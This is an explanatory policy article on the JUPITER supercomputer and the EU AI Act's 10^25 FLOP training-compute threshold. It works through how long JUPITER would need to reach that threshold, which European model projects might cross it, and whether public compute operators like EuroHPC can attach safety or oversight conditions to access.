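# Public Supercomputers and AI Compute Governance: JUPITER and the EU's 10^25 FLOP Threshold

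## JUPITER and the law's compute threshold

JUPITER, a publicly owned supercomputer at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany, is the most powerful computer in Europe. Researchers use it for chemistry, physics and climate simulation, and for training artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train. A training run using all of JUPITER would reach that threshold in weeks, so the machine could produce a model of the kind EU law singles out as a possible risk to society at large. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much control over AI a public body gains by owning such a machine. Much of the disagreement is about arithmetic and what exactly counts toward the threshold.

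### The machine

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the EU commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva inaugurated JUPITER on 5 September 2025. According to EuroHPC JU's opening announcement, *JUPITER* (2025), the machine belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. EuroHPC paid half the cost, and the German federal research ministry and the science ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, runs the machine.

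EuroHPC says JUPITER's main part, the Booster, holds approximately 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips; the exact count usually given is 23,536. Each GH200 combines a conventional processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most developers use to train large AI models.

TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, placed JUPITER fifth in the world in June 2026, with a measured speed of exactly 1 exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. The November edition, announced on the 16th, left the top ten unchanged. A Chinese system, LineShine, leads with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. JUPITER is the most energy-efficient machine of its class, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

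EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the alliance of Germany's three national supercomputing centres, jointly allocate JUPITER's computing time. Users anywhere in Europe can apply through EuroHPC's calls for proposals, whose conditions vary. Half the funding was European and half was German, but EuroHPC's announcement gives no percentages for how the computing time is split.

### Units

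A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25 is one FLOP.

FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about four years to match what JUPITER does in one second.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, summed over every machine and stage that the law counts. For example, if 1,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for ten days (864,000 seconds), the training compute is about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

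Computing centres hand out time in GPU-hours, one chip for one hour. The run just described would use 240,000 of them.

A machine's speed also depends on how precise the numbers are. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, the precision physicists need. AI training can use shorter ones, which the same chips process much faster. EuroHPC therefore advertises up to 80 exaFLOP/s of "AI performance", a figure that assumes 8-bit numbers and a shortcut for skipping zeros. No real training run reaches that speed. A run's utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that it achieves, and any estimate of training time depends heavily on it.

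### Why regulators look at computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can shape AI more effectively through compute than through data, algorithms or people. Compute is detectable because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. It is excludable because an owner can keep others off a physical machine, whereas a leaked algorithm can't be recalled. It is quantifiable because anyone who knows the number and type of chips can work out their computing capacity. It also comes from few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

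Sastry, Heim and colleagues describe three ways governments can use control over compute. Governments can gain *visibility*, for instance by requiring developers to report large training runs. They can steer *allocation* by directing computing time to work they want done. For *enforcement*, they can deny chips or cloud services to developers who break the rules. The paper also warns that poorly designed measures of this kind could damage privacy and concentrate power.

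The AI Act's threshold is a visibility measure because it brings certain models to the regulator's attention. JUPITER is clearly a means of allocating compute, but it is much less certain whether owning it adds anything to visibility or enforcement.

Compute also has a weakness as a yardstick because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it "an imperfect proxy" for capability. The Commission chose it anyway because developers can estimate it fairly easily and before training starts.

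### The rule, step by step

The extra duties apply only to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently and which developers can build into many products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Limiting the duties to general-purpose models excludes much of what a scientific computing centre does. For example, the Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems is out of scope, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

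The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces the current text of Article 51. Under that article, a general-purpose model is classified as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

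Under Article 52, the provider (roughly, the developer) must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more in practice because developers book their chips well ahead. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model even without a notification.

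With the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on the argument that safety measures have dealt with the danger. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. However, the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, and the Commission says explicitly that this is not a fixed level. As the most advanced models improve, it should become easier to show that a model only slightly over 10^25 FLOP does not belong in the class.

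A provider that stays in the class takes on the duties of Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists them:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

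Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements. They lose that exemption if a model's training compute exceeds the threshold, which could matter to a publicly funded project that plans to release its model as open source.

### How to count to 10^25

The European Commission's guidelines offer two methods. The first works from the hardware:

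C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. In one of the worked examples, training a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The second method works from the architecture of the model. For the common kind of large language model, the approximation is

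C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training run. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. To pass 10^25, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens.

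Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have estimated acceptably. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 64-bit numbers, so the low-precision arithmetic that makes JUPITER fast at AI also means its users reach the threshold sooner.

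The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and discards all but the best ten, the compute for all 100 still counts. The total excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. It also excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when a developer uses that model to train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. This is a sizeable omission because much of a distilled model's ability can come from its parent.

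### Machines, hosts and research models

JUPITER's exaFLOP/s rating measures the machine's speed, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the total compute used to train a single model. The machine itself therefore can't be above or below the threshold, though people sometimes compare the two figures as if it could. A hundred projects on JUPITER could each train a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and none of the models would come near the threshold for the presumption. A developer who did half of a training run at Jülich and half in a commercial data centre would have to count the compute from both.

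The AI Act puts these duties on the provider, not on whoever hosts the run. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A public authority can be a provider, so Jülich would be one if it released its own model, but not merely by renting or granting computing time to others. When a consortium develops the model, as is usual in European research, the Commission expects the coordinator to be the provider in most cases. A group that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The law might still affect the host indirectly. A provider that has to secure its model's physical infrastructure would need Jülich's cooperation, presumably by contract, if the model were stored on JUPITER.

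The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". So a university group could train a model past 10^25 FLOP on a public supercomputer, study it and publish the findings without ever having to notify the Commission.

The exclusion ends, however, when the model goes on the market, and the Commission's examples of that include a first upload to a public repository, even for free. The Act does require the supply to be "in the course of a commercial activity", which leaves a university some room to argue, case by case, that its release doesn't count. A project that plans from the start to release its model should probably not count on the exclusion during training either, given how early the Commission wants to hear about large runs. In the Commission's view, a model kept in-house can also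 count as placed on the market if its owner uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that unreleased models are out of scope.

### What had changed by December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

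The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can request access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. These powers are strong on paper, but a small staff has to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

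The European Parliament and Council also amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mainly gives organisations more time to prepare for the separate rules on high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, it does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

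The Commission could change the threshold without new legislation, since Article 51(3) requires it to do so by delegated act when technology makes this necessary. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, while observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). No delegated act changing the threshold appears to have followed by early December.

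## How long JUPITER would need to reach 10^25 FLOP

A developer using all of JUPITER would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days if the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. Measurements from real training runs suggest it would take two to three weeks. In practice, no project gets the whole machine. The largest grants of computing time would provide a total close to the threshold, above or below it depending on the assumptions. The times and totals below are original calculations from published inputs, not figures from JUPITER's operators.

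### Which speed to use

JUPITER's published speeds range from 1 to 90 exaFLOP/s, depending on the precision of the numbers. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, which limits the rounding errors that build up over millions of steps in a simulation. Training a language model needs much less precision. Most developers use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits.

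| Arithmetic | JUPITER's speed | Main use | Time to 10^25 FLOP at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured | 1 exaFLOP/s | simulation | 116 days |
| 16-bit, theoretical peak | 23.3 exaFLOP/s | training language models | 5 days |
| 8-bit, theoretical peak | over 40 exaFLOP/s | running models, some training | under 3 days |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | up to 90 exaFLOP/s | running specially thinned-out models | 1.3 days |

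The 16-bit figure is the right starting point for a language model. The technical handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the 16-bit peak of an NVIDIA H100 as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the GPU in JUPITER's GH200 chips belongs to the same generation. Multiplying that peak by 23,536 chips gives 23.3 exaFLOP/s. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) lists the same total.

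The figure of 116 days in the first row is misleading because it comes from dividing 10^25 by JUPITER's speed in the TOP500 ranking, which measures arithmetic that language models don't need. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, records that each GPU averaged 42.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s in JUPITER's first ranked run, less than a twentieth of the GPU's 16-bit peak.

The 8-bit figures, by contrast, overstate how fast JUPITER could train a model. Developers can do part of a training run in 8 bits, which would shorten the times below, but they usually keep the more sensitive steps at higher precision. The fastest figure also depends on a shortcut that works only if half the numbers in every small block are zeros, which isn't the case in an ordinary training run.

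### The calculation

Rearranging the Commission's hardware formula gives

time = 10^25 / (peak speed × utilisation)

JUPITER has a peak of 2.33 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the whole machine would need 5.0 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 100% utilisation, 12.4 days at 40% and 16.6 days at 30%. At 40%, the run would use about 7.0 million GPU-hours. JUPITER could supply at most 206 million in a year, so the run would take about 3.4% of its annual capacity.

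*The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats anything above 40% of peak performance as a good target. Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they spend time waiting for data. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across hundreds, which must continually exchange results. JUPITER's network makes this harder than usual. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that each GPU's connection to other nodes (groups of four chips) is 36 times slower than its link to the processor beside it.

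Simpson's post also shows how much the time depends on software. It describes tests by EUROPA, a consortium preparing to train a large open model. EUROPA's software initially processed 90 tokens per second on each GPU, and about 1,300 after a series of changes. By the 6 × P × D formula, utilisation rose from under 2% to 26%. All of JUPITER would need about nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP at the first speed and 19 days at the second.

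### What real runs achieve

The closest thing to a test of the whole machine ran a weather model called BEAST. Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues (2026), in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*, measured a peak of 3.96 exaFLOP/s on 20,480 of JUPITER's chips. That is 193 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, or 20% of the chip's 16-bit peak. At that speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 29 days.

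A weather model is an imperfect guide to language models, though. BEAST does part of its arithmetic in 32-bit formats, which are slower on these chips. Each input is a snapshot of the global atmosphere of several hundred megabytes, so the chips have to divide up the data as well as the model. Even in a baseline test on only 16 chips, they spent about a quarter of the time waiting for communication.

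The 3.96 exaFLOP/s also comes from a short speed test, using a version of the model that would have taken too long to train fully. The team trained a smaller version on 1,536 chips at 0.07 exaFLOP/s, under 5% of the chips' peak. Training it took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

Measurements of language model training on JUPITER are more encouraging. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 128 of its chips and recorded 370 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, or 37% utilisation. Their count includes attention, the operations by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. The 6 × P × D formula omits these operations and would give 30%. At the same speed per chip, the whole machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in 13 days by the first count and 16 by the second.

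That was a small model on about 0.5% of the machine. The best evidence from a full-scale run comes from Switzerland, where researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on Alps, a public supercomputer with the same GH200 chips. *Apertus* (2025), their report on the model, estimates its training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU threshold. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which implies 32% utilisation, but this excludes failures, downtime and time spent loading the model. The researchers say a realistic time, allowing for overheads, is 90 days on 4,096 chips, which lowers the effective utilisation to 21%.

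| Evidence | Chips in the run | Utilisation | Days for all of JUPITER | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | – | 40% | 12 | 7.0 million |
| 1.7-billion-parameter language model | 128 | 37% | 13 | 7.5 million |
| 70-billion-parameter language model on Alps | 4,096 | 32% | 16 | 8.9 million |
| The same, with overheads | 4,096 | 21% | 23 | 13.1 million |
| EUROPA's test model | 384 | 26% | 19 | 10.9 million |
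| BEAST, peak speed | 20,480 | 20% | 25 | 14.4 million |

The table optimistically assumes that each speed per chip would hold across all 23,536 chips. BEAST's speed per chip fell by about a quarter as it grew to 20,480 chips. EUROPA's figure is for a single copy of its model on 384 chips, but a run on the whole machine would need about 61 copies working in parallel and regularly exchanging updates. Other users can also slow a run down. Raffi and colleagues imitated the network traffic of training jobs on several supercomputers, using up to 2,400 GPUs, and found that tests in isolation can be misleading because jobs compete for the network.

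Even so, most plausible values fall between two and four weeks. JUPITER is clearly large enough to train a model above the threshold.

### Herten's estimate

Andreas Herten, a researcher at Jülich, has estimated that JUPITER could train a model with 100 billion parameters in about a week. His estimate is consistent with the calculation above, but training such a model would probably take less than 10^25 FLOP.

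In a week at 40% utilisation, JUPITER performs about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. By the 6 × P × D formula, that is enough to train a "dense" model with about 100 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, on about 9.4 trillion tokens. This is a reasonable amount of text for a model of that size. To pass 10^25 FLOP, the model would need about 17 trillion tokens, which would take about twelve days.

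### What projects are granted

JUPITER's users cannot normally get twelve days of exclusive use, since hundreds of projects share the machine. EuroLLM, a European project building multilingual models, has one of the larger ordinary grants. The grant is for 2 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the threshold.

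OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, has much more computing time. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours, divided among JUPITER, Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. A GPU-hour provides a different amount of computation on each machine. Ten million GPU-hours on JUPITER would provide 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. On Leonardo, whose chips are a generation older, they would provide about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed Nezhurina and colleagues measured there. The announcement doesn't say how the hours are divided, so the total could be above or below 10^25 FLOP.

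However, the threshold applies to each model separately, and OpenEuroLLM is spreading its computing hours over many models. Its first official model has 9.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. Training it therefore took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

A larger model with 32 billion parameters is to follow. It would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, five times Prelude's 10 trillion. With 10 trillion, it would reach only 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) says the consortium will need more computing time than the strategic grant provides. The consortium is therefore unlikely to cross the threshold with this model.

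### EUROPA's allocation

EUROPA is the most likely candidate. The consortium consists of Domyn, an AI company based in Milan, and two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. In June 2026 it won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC JU's overall computing capacity for one year, on one or more of its AI-optimised supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

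The amount of compute in a 2.5% share depends on what counts as overall capacity, which the announcement doesn't define. Raffi and colleagues give 16-bit peaks of 23.3 exaFLOP/s for JUPITER, 4.3 for Leonardo and 4.6 for LUMI. MareNostrum 5's 4,480 H100 chips add about 4.4. The four systems total 36.6 exaFLOP/s, and using 2.5% of that for a year at 40% utilisation would provide about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

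The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table converts each version of the grant into hours on JUPITER, where EUROPA did its tests. The last column uses the 26% utilisation from those tests.

| What the 2.5% is a share of | Equivalent GPU-hours on JUPITER | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER only | 5.2 million | 7.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI, by speed | 7.1 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
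| Those three and MareNostrum 5, by speed | 8.1 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| The same four, by number of chips | 11.8 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The last row assumes that EuroHPC adds up chip-hours on all four machines as if they were equal, then grants EUROPA's share on JUPITER, where each chip-hour provides more FLOP. The pool is also growing, as EuroHPC JU has recently added two supercomputers, DAEDALUS and Arrhenius, and an extension to Leonardo called LISA. At 40% utilisation, every additional exaFLOP/s of 16-bit speed in the pool would raise EUROPA's share by about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. All these figures are upper limits, since the prize is "up to" 2.5%.

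### Why a trillion parameters can stay under the threshold

The competition set a minimum number of parameters, but the AI Act's threshold is a number of operations. A model can have many parameters and use relatively few operations per token if it has a mixture-of-experts design, which EuroHPC encouraged. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. EUROPA's test model has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight at a time. Of its 951.9 billion parameters, only the 32.8 billion that are active for any one token go into the formula.

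If all 951.9 billion parameters were active, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 1.8 trillion tokens. With 32.8 billion active, it would need about 51 trillion. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, the minimum for the competition, would reach it after about 4.2 trillion. The larger model could therefore use far less training compute than the dense one if only 32.8 billion of its parameters were active.

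Fifty-one trillion tokens would be a lot for a public European project; the Swiss model on Alps used 15 trillion. Training EUROPA's test model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, and about 3.2 million GPU-hours at the measured speed. A grant of 8.1 million GPU-hours would cover about 38 trillion tokens.

The actual count may be higher, however. EUROPA's tests used sequences of 65,536 tokens, and attention requires many more operations per token as sequences get longer. If attention doubled the operations per token, the model would cross the threshold at about 25 trillion tokens. Because the Commission wants estimates accurate to within 30%, the consortium probably shouldn't rely on the simple formula. Fine-tuning and synthetic data would also add to the total.

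The final design may also differ from the test model. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the model's size as about 500 billion parameters and its expected release year as 2027. If the proportion of active parameters were the same as in the test model, about 17 billion would be active, and the model would have to be trained on about 97 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

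### Domyn's own chips

EUROPA's total could also rise if Domyn contributed its own computing power. The company is building a supercomputer called Colosseum in southern Italy, with close to 6,000 of NVIDIA's newer Grace Blackwell chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*. Its advertised speed of 115 exaFLOP/s must be for much lower precision than 16-bit, because it works out to 20,000 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, almost nine times the 16-bit peak that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives for a Blackwell chip. The advertised speed is five times JUPITER's 16-bit peak, but the difference in precision means the two can't be compared directly.

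In 16-bit arithmetic, Colosseum would have a peak of about 13 exaFLOP/s, a little over half of JUPITER's. At 40% utilisation, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 22 days. The announcements of EUROPA's award mention only EuroHPC's machines, and Domyn doesn't appear to have said that it will use Colosseum for this model. If Domyn did use it, two weeks at that utilisation would add about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to bring several of the totals in the table above over the threshold.

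### If EUROPA's model crossed the threshold

As the coordinator, Domyn would probably be the provider. It would therefore have to notify the Commission, most likely before the main training run began, and take on the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The research exclusion would be of little help because the consortium plans to release the model, and the open-source exemptions would no longer apply.

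Domyn could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This would be awkward because EuroHPC described the competition as a search for a model that would outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. If the model met that goal, the Commission could classify it as a model with systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

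## The case that public compute gives oversight and research access

Few projects on JUPITER will come near 10^25 FLOP, but supporters of public compute think a public machine helps to govern AI well below that level. They argue that it helps oversight, because an operator that allocates computing time knows who is training what and can attach conditions. They also argue that it helps research, because people outside the big AI companies can use it to train their own models and examine how those models work. The research argument is currently stronger. Europe's public operators have most of the powers that the oversight argument relies on, but their published rules make little use of them for safety.

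### Proposals for attaching conditions

The clearest version of the oversight argument dates from 2023, when the British government was considering a national computing service for AI researchers. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, a group that included researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed "tiered access". Users who wanted more computing time would have to do more in return, such as demonstrating responsible use or submitting their systems to outside review. The paper argued that the most advanced systems develop abilities that are hard to predict, and that only very large training runs produce such systems, so stricter checks on those runs would affect almost no one else.

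They also wanted companies to report their largest training runs and sellers of very large amounts of compute to vet their customers, as banks must. Their proposals covered private data centres as well as public ones.

Davies and Vipra (2025) make a similar recommendation in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The study drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US. They suggest that public facilities could require users to publish their findings, share their trained models and carry out safety tests, with regulators and standards bodies helping to design the tests. They also warn that heavy conditions could deter valuable research. In practice, the most common conditions they found were open publication and the use of particular licences.

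*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, calls the same idea "conditional computing". It ranks AI infrastructure on a six-level scale of "publicness" and places Europe's AI Factories, which combine EuroHPC's supercomputers with support for companies and researchers, third from the bottom. The public has a fair amount of control over them, but the white paper considers their public character "unclear" unless the operators set specific conditions for access. On this view, a government that buys a supercomputer and allocates computing time by scientific merit hasn't yet done much to steer AI.

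These proposals all include conditions, but for different purposes. Whittlestone and colleagues worry about dangerous capabilities. Sieker and colleagues worry mainly about a few companies controlling AI, and advise governments to treat it as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their usual example of a good condition is openness, which could conflict with safety if a model has dangerous capabilities.

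### What an operator can see

The operator of a supercomputer knows who has an account, how many chips each job uses and for how long. That is enough to calculate an upper limit on a project's training compute without seeing any code or data. Even at 100% utilisation, JUPITER's chips would need 2.8 million GPU-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.4 million in 8-bit. A project granted fewer than 1.4 million GPU-hours therefore can't reach the threshold on JUPITER alone.

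A large grant is harder to interpret because the project may divide its hours among many small models, as OpenEuroLLM does, or do part of a run elsewhere. EuroHPC allocates time on supercomputers across Europe, so unlike the owner of a single data centre, it can add up what one project receives on several of them.

GPU-hours also don't indicate a project's purpose. Someone could fine-tune a powerful model whose weights are public to remove its safeguards, using a tiny fraction of the compute it took to train the original. An operator that based access tiers only on GPU-hours would miss this, so it would also have to ask what applicants intend to do.

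A commercial cloud company can see much the same things about its customers, and can cut them off too, but a public operator has more discretion. It chooses among applicants and often charges them nothing, so it can attach conditions to access. It can also add a new condition to its next call for proposals, whereas a government would generally need a law to impose the same condition on private data centres.

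### EuroHPC's access rules

EuroHPC already has a kind of tiered access. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* describes three access modes for companies, and slides by EuroHPC JU (2025) explain how EuroHPC selects users for each.

| Access mode | Size of grant | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | small, for beginners | first come, first served; access within two working days |
| Fast Lane | up to 50,000 GPU-hours | first come, first served; approval within four working days |
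| Large Scale | over 50,000 GPU-hours | evaluation after regular cut-off dates |

The boundary between Fast Lane and Large Scale is 50,000 GPU-hours, which would provide about 7 × 10^22 FLOP on JUPITER's chips at 40% utilisation. This is slightly less than the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, so the boundary happens to fall in a sensible place for AI governance. But there are no tiers above Large Scale. Reaching 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation would take 140 times as many GPU-hours, and a company asking for that many would still be in the Large Scale mode.

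Scientists apply through other calls, with more thorough reviews. In Regular Access, which is for large scientific projects, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals by "scientific and technical excellence", according to EuroHPC JU. The call supplies templates for a project plan, a progress report and a final report, so the reviewers learn a good deal about the work. Reviewers for an earlier AI call scored each proposal out of five on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on quality of implementation (EuroHPC JU, 2024). To pass, a proposal needed at least three points on every criterion and ten in total.

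EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list a few general commitments for users who are awarded computing time. They must acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the results, and submit a final report. Individual calls can add further terms. Neither the general commitments nor the three criteria include a safety evaluation. According to the 2025 slides, companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU funding programme for start-ups, skip even the ordinary evaluation and have priority.

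In September 2023, the EU announced a condition on developers' conduct. Start-ups would get time on EU supercomputers if they committed to the AI Pact, a set of principles and guidelines, according to Digital Watch's *EU expands supercomputer access to ethical and responsible AI startups*. The general commitments in the *FAQs* don't mention the pact.

EuroHPC's rules also cover only part of the time on its machines. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts its share at 35% to 50%, depending on the class of machine, but these figures predate JUPITER. Davies and Vipra note that member states control the rest. If EuroHPC introduced a safety condition, a developer might avoid it by applying for national time, unless the host countries adopted the same condition.

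### Scientific review is not safety review

A panel looking for scientific excellence could easily favour the projects that most need a safety review. A plan to train an unusually capable model would score well on innovation and impact, but that capability might also make the model dangerous. Experts in physics or computer engineering may also lack specialist knowledge of how people misuse AI models.

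Supporters of tiered access could reply that the hardest part of the process already exists. Applicants for large grants describe their plans, experts read them, and users report back. EuroHPC could add an AI safety specialist to the panel for only the largest grants. With a cutoff of 1.4 million GPU-hours, the minimum for reaching 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, the extra review would apply to EuroLLM's grant of 2 million but not to the vast majority of users.

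Such a review would have to continue after the application stage, because a model can't be tested before training begins. At first, the panel could check only whether the developers had a credible plan for testing the model and protecting its weights. The tests would come during and after training, and each further block of computing time could perhaps depend on the results. EuroHPC's progress reports would be a natural place to ask for those results.

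The reply is convincing about cost, I think any operator would find, only if the extra review stays confined to a few projects.

EuroHPC promotes its AI Factories partly on speed, and EuroHPC JU (2026) promises start-ups and other small companies access with "minimal administrative overhead". A safety questionnaire for every Fast Lane user would break that promise, but a review of a handful of projects a year would not.

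### The conditions of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won, is the best test of how Europe uses its discretion. The winner was to receive one of the largest grants of public computing time in Europe, so the organisers could ask for a lot in return. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) sets out the main conditions.

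| Condition | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Companies established in the EU and under EU control | sovereignty |
| A private company as leader | industrial policy |
| At least 400 billion parameters | capability |
| Experience with models of over 100 billion parameters | competence |
| Expertise in all official EU languages | competence and inclusion |
| Open weights and architecture | openness |
| Full alignment with the AI Act | legal compliance, including safety |

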